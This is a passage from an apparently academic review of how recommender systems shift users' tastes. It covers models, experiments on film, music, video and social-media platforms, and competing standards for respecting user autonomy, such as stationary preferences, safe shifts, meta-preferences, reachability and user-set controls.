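A lottery needs less information partly because its target doesn't depend on the user's sensitivity. The same probabilities pull users with different sensitivities towards the same preference, although at different speeds. The optimal feedback policy does depend on sensitivity, so in the one-user example, changing $a$ changes both the best steady state and the recommendation needed to reach it.

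The form of the viewer's response can matter more. The earlier lottery, which shows a comedy 60.5% of the time and a mixed film otherwise, holds a viewer at 20 degrees under biased assimilation and would bring them to about 23 degrees under the attraction rule. The results differ much more for a 70–30 lottery over a pure comedy and a pure horror film, which collapses a comedy lover's preference to 0 degrees under biased assimilation but brings it to about 23 degrees under attraction.

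A lottery also can't detect a mistake in its target. A feedback policy could detect one when the viewer's reactions don't fit the target, provided that it can estimate preferences from those reactions without disturbing those preferences too much.

Feedback alone doesn't solve the problem of people who change for their own reasons. If a friend introduces the viewer to horror films and the viewer comes to love them, the lottery will pull the viewer back to 20 degrees. Mariano and Frasca's policy would do the same, because it calculates its baseline from inner beliefs that it treats as fixed.

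## What experiments on people and platforms show

All the results so far assume a certain sensitivity of preferences to recommendations. To measure that sensitivity, researchers have to show that recommendations changed what a person likes, which is much harder than showing that they changed what the person watched.

### Why viewing records are not enough

Suppose a film service's records show that people who saw 50 comedies on their home page in January watched more comedies in June than people who saw five. The January comedies may have changed their tastes, but the same pattern would appear even if nobody's taste had changed, because the service showed more comedies to people it predicted already liked them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this circularity as a severe obstacle to research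 on how media change preferences.

An early study of the film-rating site MovieLens, by Nguyen and colleagues in 2014, had this problem. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, it found that recommendations narrowed over time. It also found that people who used the recommendations watched more varied films than people who did not, as *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) notes. But people who follow recommendations may be more curious to begin with, so the comparison can't show that the recommender caused the difference.

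Research on YouTube has produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study concluding that YouTube's recommendations reinforce people's political beliefs, and another finding that they may stop reflecting a user's earlier preferences after enough new interactions. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compares real users' viewing with that of automated accounts that follow the recommendations. It concludes that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's viewing has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that any effect of the recommendations is moderating. However, bots have no tastes for recommendations to change, and the real users' preferences may partly result from years of earlier recommendations.

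Random assignment breaks the link between what people already like and what they see. The recommendations themselves do not have to be random, because researchers can randomly assign each person to one of two fully personalised recommenders. Most of the experiments below assign people to feeds or rankings in this way.

People may watch different films without having different tastes. Someone may notice a film because it was recommended, or learn from the recommendation that they would probably enjoy it, without any change in what they enjoy. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on MovieLens that separates these two effects. For each user, the researchers randomly chose some films to ask about and recommend, and others only to ask about. To detect a change in taste, they would also have to stop the recommendations, offer everyone the same choices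 and check whether the groups still chose differently.

### Displayed predictions change reported liking

Some services display a predicted rating beside each item. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers randomly raised or lowered this prediction before people rated the item. Each one-star change in the prediction moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, television shows, songs and jokes, even when people rated them immediately after watching or listening.

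Predicted ratings also affected what people would pay. In one set of experiments, participants named their own price for songs, from 0 to 99 cents. A predicted rating one star higher raised the price by almost 20%, even when participants had to listen to a sample first.

These experiments measured ratings and prices within a single session. Adomavicius and colleagues say little research has tested whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month. Displaying predicted ratings also seems essential, because lists of top recommendations without them had no discernible effect on how people rated the items. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the kind of preference change in the models, which comes from seeing the content itself.

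But anchoring on a displayed prediction makes real preference change harder to measure. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, with a sensitivity of 0.1, watching one comedy raises a viewer's affinity for comedy from 0.50 to 0.54. If affinities from −1 to 1 correspond to ratings from one to five stars, this is a rise of 0.07 stars. Displaying a prediction one star higher has about five times that effect on the viewer's rating. The researchers tested seven ways of displaying predictions. Graphical displays reduced the bias, but none of the seven removed it.

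Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether these errors build up through the feedback loop. In the simplest case, they shrink. If a user would rate a film 3 but the system displays a prediction of 4, the user rates it 3.35. If the system then displays 3.35 for a similar film, the user rates that one 3.12, so the ratings return towards the user's real opinion. Anchoring alone would not cause preference collapse in this case.

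### Twelve weeks of unfamiliar music

Few studies follow people for longer periods. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, describes work on the long-term effects of recommenders as sparse, and most of the studies it reviews are simulations.

Porcaro and colleagues ran one of the few such experiments with real people. They recruited 110 listeners from Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew relatively little about electronic music. After four weeks without recommendations, the participants received 20 three-minute mixes, one every weekday for four weeks. One group heard a different genre of electronic music each day, and the other heard only trance. The recommendations then stopped for another four weeks. The analysis covers the 94 people who took part often enough.

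The study mainly measured openness, scored from 0 to 5 by how often people said they would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music. Between the start and end of the study, the share willing to do so at least once a week rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. The median score was 4 throughout. With both groups combined, the increase in openness was borderline significant just after the 20 sessions (p = 0.05) and not significant four weeks later (p = 0.16).

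Porcaro and colleagues conclude that the influence of recommendations on openness fades quickly once the recommendations stop. Their evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the estimated effects at the two dates were almost the same size. The experiment also lacked a control group that received no electronic music, so some of the change could come from participants answering the same questions six times or wanting to please the researchers.

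A second test measured automatic associations by timing how quickly people sorted genre names together with pleasant or unpleasant words. The average association began slightly positive and moved towards neutral, whereas mere exposure should have made it more positive. But the test is noisy. People's first and last scores correlated at only 0.34, so people with extreme first scores would tend to score closer to the average later even if their attitudes had not changed.

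Variety had no detectable effect on openness. The two groups' final scores differed by 0.09 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But variety increased curiosity. After a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened an optional playlist of the full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group, although the varied group liked the music slightly less.

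The varied group also learned more about the genre. At first, 79% disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, but only about half did after the sessions. Some of the apparent change in taste may therefore come from people discovering that a genre includes music they would always have liked.

The results fit the attraction rule slightly better than biased assimilation. Under biased assimilation, people who dislike electronic music should like it less with each mix they hear. The varied group disliked more of its sessions, and more strongly, yet more of its members became willing to listen weekly. This is weak evidence, because few participants were unwilling at the start.

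Porcaro and colleagues report that Liang and Willemsen increased listeners' exploration of distant genres, in both the short and the long term, with design choices such as putting those genres at the top of the recommendation list. This shows that ordering can change what people explore, which is necessary for steering, but it does not establish that their tastes changed.

*RecField* (2026) reports a user study of a film-browsing interface. Compared with participants who had no recommendation feature, those who had one said that their favourite finds broadened their preferences more, but they did not rate the films as more unexpected. The broadening was self-reported, and people can feel that a film has widened their taste without choosing differently afterwards.

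### Slanted video recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change political attitudes as well as what people watch. They built a website that looked like YouTube and used recommendations taken from YouTube. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total.

In the first three experiments, people answered questions about their attitudes and returned a week later to watch videos. The researchers randomly assigned each person a first video and one of two recommenders. After each video, the slanted recommender offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, while the balanced recommender offered two from each. People chose up to five videos in a session of 15 to 30 minutes and then answered the questions again. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally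 extreme or became more extreme.

The recommenders changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their attitudes. The choice of first video did affect the attitudes of ideological moderates, so the videos could change some people's minds. The researchers stress that they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users.

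Liu, Hu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led participants to watch more balanced news, but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In both experiments, researchers changed what people saw and did much more easily than what they believed.

Tastes in music may be easier to change than political attitudes. A person may have held a view on gun control for decades and have friends who share it. The experiments also measured opinions on policy, not whether people came to prefer more political videos.

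### Feeds switched on and off

In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two large related experiments in which reducing people's exposure to like-minded sources or to reshared posts did not make their attitudes less polarised.

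In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for effects in both directions. In 2023, they paid US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected party identification or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party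 and the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative political activists, and users kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who did not switch.

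A recommender can therefore have a lasting effect without permanently changing taste. If a viewer subscribes to ten comedy channels during a month of comedy recommendations, the channels keep supplying comedies after the recommendations stop. An experiment that only switches a recommender off could miss this effect, as the Meta experiment may have done.

The asymmetry might also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who stayed with the default, so the two halves of the experiment compared different kinds of users. The researchers also surveyed people while they were still supposed to be using their assigned feed. They did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people to see whether their views returned to what they had been.

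Changing how much people see of particular kinds of posts has had clearer effects on polarisation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,256 X users over ten days before the 2024 US election. Participants who saw more antidemocratic content became more hostile to the other party and felt more negative emotions.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compares five alternative rankings with platforms' default rankings in a large field experiment. Four of the alternatives aimed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. Three of the ten prespecified outcomes changed significantly: polarisation (which fell), positive experiences on the platform, and active time. If the rankings had no effect, ten tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 0.5 significant results on average, so three are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

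Momentary reactions may be larger than lasting ones. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes a study in which Twitter users reported their feelings after reading individual posts. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made users feel better about their own political group and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. The study did not establish whether these feelings lasted.

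All these experiments change the feeds of a limited number of people on a platform that otherwise stays the same, so they can't detect the effects of creators adapting to an algorithm. In the model by Lin and colleagues, those effects drive polarisation. To test for them, researchers would have to change the recommendations for whole communities, including creators.

### Random traffic on working platforms

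Platforms insert random or exploratory items mainly to learn what people like and to check predictions about items they would otherwise rarely show.

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes random recommendation on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in 2022, each time the system prepared a list of videos for a selected user, it had a fixed chance of replacing one with a random video from a set of 7,583. The company did not tell users about the replacements and has not disclosed the probability. The published data cover 27,285 users who each saw at least ten random videos, with 1,186,059 showings of random videos in total.

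That is about 43 random videos per person. The same users received around 322 million ordinary recommendations over a month. If they used the app at a steady rate, random videos made up roughly 0.7% of what they saw during the experiment.

Randomising 0.7% of a feed could do little to protect a user's preferences. Under the attraction rule, a user's long-run taste is the average of what they see. If the rest of the feed stays the same, that average moves only 0.7% of the way from the personalised feed's average to the average of random recommendations, compared with 5% of the way if 5% of the feed is random.

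Random insertions could still help measure how tastes change. Because chance decides which users see a random comedy, researchers could compare how those users and others later respond to comedies. The comparison would need care, because the recommender learns from a user's reaction to the random comedy and may show that user more or fewer comedies afterwards. Gao and colleagues suggest five uses for the data from random insertions, including correcting biased predictions and testing new recommenders offline, but not measuring preference change.

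Exploration can also help new videos reach viewers. A new upload has no viewing history, so a system that relies on past engagement may never show it. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test at Google with about ten million recent videos. The researchers split the videos into ten groups and used one exploration slot to show videos from a single group to 6% of users. Engagement fell by 0.05%, and more videos reached viewers.

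Exploration can do more harm when the exploratory items suit users badly. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that these items often don't match users' interests, so platforms see exploration as a risk to satisfaction. The Google test explored only recent videos and used a model to match them to users, so its results do not show that uniformly random recommendation would do as little harm.

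An ordinary test, which splits only the users, can miss the benefits of exploration. Suppose half the users receive exploratory videos and help the system discover a good new comedian. The system will then recommend the comedian to everyone, including the other half, so the two groups show no difference. To avoid this, the Google researchers split the videos as well as the users, so that discoveries in one group did not reach the other.

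Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used this approach on a large short-video platform. They measured how exploration increases the number of videos that find an audience, and then how a larger pool of videos affects users' long-term experience. They conclude that exploration has long-term value that standard tests do not detect.

Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* that recommenders have an inherent need to explore. They challenge the common view that exploration makes users' experience worse now and helps only later, by improving predictions.

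None of this research tests whether exploration preserves users' initial tastes. Satisfaction might rise because people find better videos, because they discover interests they already had, or because their tastes move towards what the platform offers. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, a larger pool of videos helps only if the new videos differ in kind from the old ones.

No published trial appears to have used randomised recommendation to hold people's preferences in place or move them to a chosen target. Porcaro and colleagues came closest to testing a change in taste, but they randomly assigned people to fixed sequences of music and did not adjust recommendation probabilities for each listener.

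### How sensitive tastes may be

The illustrative sensitivity of 0.1 is almost certainly too high for political opinions. Under the attraction rule, with opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, watching one video at +1 instead of one at −1 would open a gap of 0.2, a tenth of the scale. If the slanted recommender had led people to watch, on average, even one more video from the same side, an effect of that size should have been easy to detect among thousands of participants.

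The music study gives a very rough estimate of the sensitivity of taste. At the end of the study, participants rated their openness to electronic music at 3.48 out of 5, on average, and recalled it as 2.94 before the study. If the music was pulling them towards 5, it closed 26% of the gap in 20 sessions, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.015 per session. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole change to the music and relies on participants' memory.

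The X experiment implies a much smaller effect per item. Suppose the posts in the two feeds differ by one standard deviation of users' opinions, which is only a guess, and each participant saw 100 posts a day for 50 days. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations then implies a sensitivity of about 0.000026 per post, or 0.0026 per day. If the feeds differed by half as much, the sensitivity would roughly double.

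A tiny effect per item can still matter to heavy users. The Kuaishou users in the published data received about 12,000 ordinary recommendations a month. At a sensitivity of 0.000026 per item, these would close about a quarter of the gap between a user's taste and the content in one month, if nothing pulled the taste back. Short videos may not have the same effect as posts on X, but the example shows why low sensitivity does not rule out collapse.

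Whether small effects accumulate matters more. The table below compares two versions of the attraction rule that would both produce the shift of 0.12 after 50 days. Opinions have no tendency to return to their baseline in the first version, while in the second they move 1% of the way back each day. The second version therefore needs recommendations to have a slightly stronger effect to produce the same shift.

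| | No pull back | Pull back of 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily sensitivity | 0.0026 | 0.0033 |
| Shift after 50 days | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Shift after a year | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Shift in the long run | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Share of the shift left ten weeks after exposure ends | 100% | 50% |

The first version leads to complete collapse onto the recommended content, while the second stops a quarter of the way there. A seven-week experiment can't distinguish them, but one that kept measuring people after the recommendations stopped could. Porcaro and colleagues did this for four weeks, but a pull of 1% a day would remove only about a quarter of a shift in that time, far too little for a study of 94 people to detect.

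## What respecting a user's autonomy would require

Even if researchers could measure exactly how recommendations change taste, someone would still have to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that any recommendation policy influences preferences, so a service can't respect its users by leaving their preferences unchanged. It needs a standard for judging its effects, and the standards researchers have proposed lead to different judgements even in ordinary cases.

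Suppose a listener loves pop and dislikes jazz, with a preference vector of (0.8, −0.6) for the two genres. If she listened to around thirty jazz songs over a few months, she would come to love jazz too, and her vector would become (0.8, 0.6). Neither she nor the service knows this would happen. Biased assimilation rules out such a change, but the attraction rule and the acquired-taste model allow changes like it.

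### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern's goal of stationary preferences penalises any departure from a user's initial taste, so under this goal the service should not play her jazz. The goal is clear and measurable, and a designer can apply it without a theory of good taste.

If the listener comes to love jazz, the inner product of her old and new tastes is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so the system loses 0.72 on every later song. If the service instead plays her pop until she cares about nothing else, her vector becomes (1, 0), the inner product is 0.8, and the loss is 0.2. By this measure, a complete collapse onto pop is less than a third as bad as learning to love jazz.

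The inner product measures how far a taste has moved, not whether the person now enjoys more things or fewer. It also treats a dislike as worth protecting, even one that comes from never having listened properly.

The starting point is also a problem, because the "initial" preference is only the taste a person had when the system first measured it. This listener may have spent the previous three years with a rival service that played her nothing but pop, in which case the new service would be preserving its rival's influence. Her parents, friends and local radio stations shaped her taste before that, and the day she signed up is no better a reference point than any other.

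Carroll and colleagues use initial preferences as one of their two reference points, but they call the idea very crude and say they don't want a system to actively keep preferences static. Comparing current preferences with initial ones is more useful as a warning sign. If thousands of users' preferences shift in the same direction after a software update, somebody should find out why, even if some of those users are happy with the change.

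### Comparing with a world without the recommender

Tastes change anyway, so a designer could penalise only departures from the way they would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues build this idea into what they call safe shifts, which are changes that the designer trusts not to be especially harmful. They measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift by

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

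Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ is their preference under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preference they would have had under the safe shift.

Suppose the listener has come to love jazz and picks a jazz-pop song at (0.8, 0.6). By her current taste, the song is worth 1. What it adds to the distance depends on what would have happened otherwise:

- If she would have gone on disliking jazz, the song is worth 0.28 by the safe preference and adds 0.72.
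- If she would have become indifferent to jazz, at (1, 0), it is worth 0.8 and adds 0.2.
- If she would have discovered jazz through a friend, it is worth 1 and adds nothing.

The measure also detects a change in taste only through the songs she picks. If she keeps choosing pure pop songs, each worth 0.8 under both her old and new tastes, the distance is zero even though she now loves jazz.

Any judgement about autonomy therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is a user who has access to all content, can take all of it in, and fully controls how their own preferences develop. No such user exists to supply data, so they substitute one who sees random lists of items, which removes the recommender's power to select. They call the resulting changes in preferences "natural preference shifts", although they acknowledge that random lists can affect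 what users believe is available.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Random lists are a strange model of life without a recommender, since people without one hear what their friends play and what is on the radio. "Random" can also have several meanings. If a catalogue has nine pop songs for every jazz song, drawing songs at random gives the listener 10% jazz, while drawing a genre at random and then a song gives her 50%. Under the attraction rule, her long-run taste for pop and jazz would be (0.9, 0.1) in the first case and (0.5, 0.5) in the second. The designer would have to decide which of these is her natural taste.

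The drift that random recommendation caused in Carroll and colleagues' simulation has the same problem, because it partly reflects what the feed supplied. A listener who gives up on jazz because a random feed rarely plays it has adapted to a shortage. It is hard to see why this change would be more her own than one caused by a recommender.

Another baseline, which needs no random lists, is the preferences people would have had if they had never used the recommender. According to Ashton and Franklin, Everitt and colleagues showed that a recommender that serves people according to those preferences has no incentive to manipulate them. But if the listener would never have come across jazz on her own, this system would keep serving her old taste even after she had come to love jazz.

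Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They defend this as caution and say that a large departure from the safe shifts should prompt further investigation. This is reasonable when a person investigates. During training, however, the penalty applies automatically, so a recommender that might have introduced a listener to jazz learns to avoid doing so.

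### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some people want their tastes to change and are glad when a recommender helps. They propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Applied to jazz, their classification looks like this:

| | Likes jazz | Dislikes jazz |
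|---|---|---|
| Glad about it | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Whether the service should play jazz to a listener who dislikes it depends on whether she wants to like it. Playing it would help her if she feels left out when her friends go to jazz concerts and wishes she enjoyed them, but would work against her if she is happy to dislike jazz. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but, like the listener who wishes she enjoyed jazz, wants to like them more, because disliking them means missing out on so many dishes.

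What people wish about their present tastes can differ from what they wish about their future ones. Someone can be embarrassed by a guilty pleasure and still not want to lose it. Ashton and Franklin therefore treat conative preferences, which concern what a person will like later, as a separate category. A recommender can fail people by changing a taste they want to keep or by trapping them in a taste they want to leave, and the goal of stationary preferences guards only against the first failure.

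People also care how their tastes change, and Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes preference-change preferences. Suppose the listener has told the service she would like to appreciate jazz. It could put one jazz album a week in a labelled list, or it could secretly place jazz songs straight after her favourites so that some of her good mood carries over. Both methods might bring her to (0.8, 0.6), but the second hides the service's influence from her. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. They also cite Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice.

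Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin side with those who say it doesn't, since a person can know how a technique works and still fall for it. On this view, telling a listener that the service places jazz after her favourite songs would not be enough to make the practice acceptable, because she would also have to agree to it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users to agree to preference changes in advance. If a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences, it could describe the change and ask whether they wanted it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch. They also suggest that a system show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone listed as a fan of 1970s musicals could then confirm this or tell the system to treat the evidence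 as an anomaly.

Consent works less well for acquired tastes. The listener can agree to hear thirty jazz songs, but she has to decide before she knows what loving jazz is like. Asking her afterwards doesn't help much, because people usually approve of the tastes they have. She would probably say she was glad to have discovered jazz. But if the service had narrowed her taste to pop instead, she might be just as pleased with her feed, like the users with collapsed preferences in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

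A user's wishes about her own tastes, or meta-preferences, can also conflict with those tastes. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to be a jazz lover wouldn't justify months of music she can't stand. Some theories instead rely on what people would want with full information and time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues reply that relying on such preferences is itself a meta-preference, which not everyone shares, because some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

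Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preference first and then legitimately change the preference. It could show the listener articles about how sophisticated jazz fans are, wait until she wished she liked jazz, and then offer to help her like it. They leave open how easily a system could do this.

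The listener may also have no meta-preference for the service to follow, since many people have never asked themselves whether they would like to enjoy a genre they ignore.

### Guaranteeing access

Another approach examines what users can reach instead of judging their tastes. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, say that a user can reach an item if some allowed change to their ratings would make the system recommend it. They define a user's recourse as the share of unseen items the user can reach, and a catalogue's availability as the share of items at least one user can reach.

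A system that recommends only the item with the highest predicted score can leave some items unavailable to every user. Suppose a music service represents a pop song by the vector (1, 0), a jazz song by (0, 1) and a mild blend by (0.5, 0.5). The blend's score is always halfway between the other two, so it can never beat both, whatever the listener's taste. In general, the only items such a system can recommend are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the item vectors.

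Dean and colleagues tested models trained on ratings of 10,681 films. With vectors of 16 entries, only about 60% of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 of them, compared with about 99% for vectors of 256 or 512 entries. Their test finds only some of the available films, so the true shares may be higher. The unavailable films tended to have fewer ratings and lower average scores. This pattern could perpetuate itself, because a film the system never recommends gets few new ratings.

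Larger models require more ratings from their users. If every item is available, a user can reach all of them by controlling one rating for each entry in the model's vectors, provided the rated items are different enough. That would be 512 ratings for the largest model, and most people never rate that many films. When users could only react to five new films, they could reach more of the catalogue in the smaller models, and slightly more when the five films were random than when they were the system's top predictions. Similar films give a user less control, since rating five comedies reveals little about the user's other tastes.

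Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extend the idea to systems that choose at random. They measure the highest probability of recommendation that a user can bring about:

$$\rho^\star(u,i) = \max_{a \in A_u} P(\text{the system recommends } i \text{ to } u \text{ after } a)$$

Here $A_u$ is the set of actions open to user $u$, such as changing five old ratings. Dividing $\rho^\star$ by the probability without any special action gives the lift, which measures how much influence the user has.

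For the listener, let the service choose between a pop song and a jazz song using the softmax rule from earlier, and suppose she can use her ratings to change its estimate of her taste from (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1). (In this example, $a$ without a subscript is the exploitation parameter again.)

| Exploitation parameter $a$ | Chance of jazz by default | Highest chance she can bring about | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
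| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 88% | 15 |
| 10 | 0.00008% | 99.995% | 1.2 million |

Completely random recommendations give a user jazz half the time but no control. As exploitation increases, she gains control, but she hears almost no jazz unless she acts. Curmei and colleagues caution that a very high lift may mainly reflect a tiny default probability.

Let $\rho^\star$ be the highest probability of being recommended that a user can give an item by changing her own ratings or behaviour. As exploitation increases without limit, $\rho^\star$ provably tends to 1 for items that the user could make the system's top choice, and to 0 for all other items. A listener can therefore get a song that she could never make the top choice only if the system recommends with some randomness, but that randomness takes control away from a listener who knows what she wants.

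A designer can sometimes remove this conflict by adding one entry to every item vector so that all of them have the same length. The blend becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), while the pop and jazz songs get a zero in the new entry. Users also start with a zero there, so no prediction changes. But a listener whose ratings move her estimated vector to (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) now gives the blend a score of 1 and the other two songs 0.5. Every item becomes reachable without losing accuracy if she rates a sufficiently varied set of songs, at least one more than the number of entries in the original vectors.

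Curmei and colleagues also audited models of film, music and news recommendation. On the film data, they compared matrix factorisation with a nearest-neighbour method, which scores a film from the user's ratings of similar films. Under both methods, films with higher average ratings were more likely to be recommended by default, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.95. When users did everything possible to reach other films, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but stayed at 0.94 for nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour method favours such films whatever its users do.

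These figures are upper limits on what people can achieve. Real users don't know how the model works internally, and the measure covers only one round of recommendations. In the example, the listener can reach jazz only by telling the system that she loves music she currently dislikes.

Access helps a listener who has decided to try jazz, and it leaves that decision to her. It does nothing for a listener who never thinks of trying jazz, and a test for access can't detect preference collapse. A service could play a listener pop until she wanted nothing else and still pass the test, as long as she could have asked for jazz at any time.

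### Letting users set the direction

People shouldn't have to send false signals to get different recommendations. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a system that takes requests in ordinary language, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". It adds a term to the usual score:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w\,v(u,i,r)$$

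The first term is the usual prediction, based mainly on engagement. The second estimates how well item $i$ satisfies user $u$'s request $r$, and $w$ sets how much the request counts. During training, a language model judges how well sample items fit sample requests, and a smaller model is trained to reproduce those judgements. Each new request then needs only one run of the language model, however large the catalogue is.

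The researchers first tested how closely a simulated user could make one person's film recommendations resemble another's. Filters for genre and decade closed most of the gap when the two people had very different tastes. Adding language requests closed about 30% to 45% of what remained.

They then asked 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, to look for films for eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and requests. On a seven-point scale, people rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5% with requests. They marked 16% of recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without. That difference was not significant, although a study this small could miss a moderate effect. The participants were mostly film enthusiasts, and the study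 didn't follow them to see whether their tastes changed.

One participant shortened a detailed request after realising, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". She was in effect asking for exploration on terms she set herself.

In a larger test at the Chinese company Alibaba, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, added typed commands to the home page of a large shopping platform. Over three months, negative feedback fell by 0.71%, the range of product categories that people clicked on grew by 1.44%, and the total value of sales rose by 1.40%. User control can therefore be profitable, at least in shopping. But about 57% of the commands were complaints about what people had seen. If listeners behave like these shoppers, the listener in the example is more likely to ban jazz than to ask for it.

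Without such tools, users can steer recommendations only through what they click. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by having 26 language-model agents use several recommenders. In one test, the agents had to find as many items of a chosen kind as possible. After 200 rounds, they had together found only about 55% of the targets, so a single user would probably find fewer. After 20 rounds, they had found 19.6% of the war films but only three of the 44 film noirs (6.8%).

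Changing the general direction of the recommendations was easier. When agents with a strong established interest began to pursue the opposite one, the recommendations mostly kept to the old interest at first, then switched after about nine rounds. A listener could probably move her feed from pop towards jazz this way, but might still find only the best-known jazz. Zhou and colleagues found that recommenders kept favouring popular items even when the agents tried to avoid them. The researchers ran these recommenders themselves, on film and toy data, so a commercial platform might respond differently.

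User control fits the idea of autonomy well because the person affected makes the decision. But people can only ask for what they can imagine wanting, and any service needs a default for when they ask for nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use existing controls and that the controls often don't work. The default therefore largely determines what most users see.

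### Whether a random default is less manipulative

A default that includes some exploration gives the listener a chance to discover jazz and lets the service learn from her reaction. But she did not choose to be shown the exploratory recommendations, and somebody has to set their probabilities.

Random recommendation is arguably less manipulative because a fixed lottery ignores the user's reactions. The manipulative systems in the earlier simulations learned which sequence of items would change a user and then showed that sequence. A fixed lottery can't learn that she is easier to influence late at night, or that hearing music she hates makes her click more on music she likes. Its rule is also easy to state, and checking it is simpler than checking whether a system with billions of parameters has learned to manipulate its users. If a service says that one song in ten is drawn at random from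 the whole catalogue, an auditor can count the draws.

One objection is that random recommendations still change people's preferences, and whoever sets the probabilities decides how. If the feed is 90% pop and 10% jazz, the listener's affinity for jazz rises from −0.6 to 0.1 under the attraction rule. Under biased assimilation it goes to zero, because pop comes to dominate her taste. Her taste changes in both cases, although no one designed the feed to change it. Even if every song has an equal chance of being recommended, a company can add thousands of songs of the kind it wants to promote. And when a designer calculates the probabilities to reach a target, as in Dean and Morgenstern's method, the target is still deliberate even though the recommendations are random.

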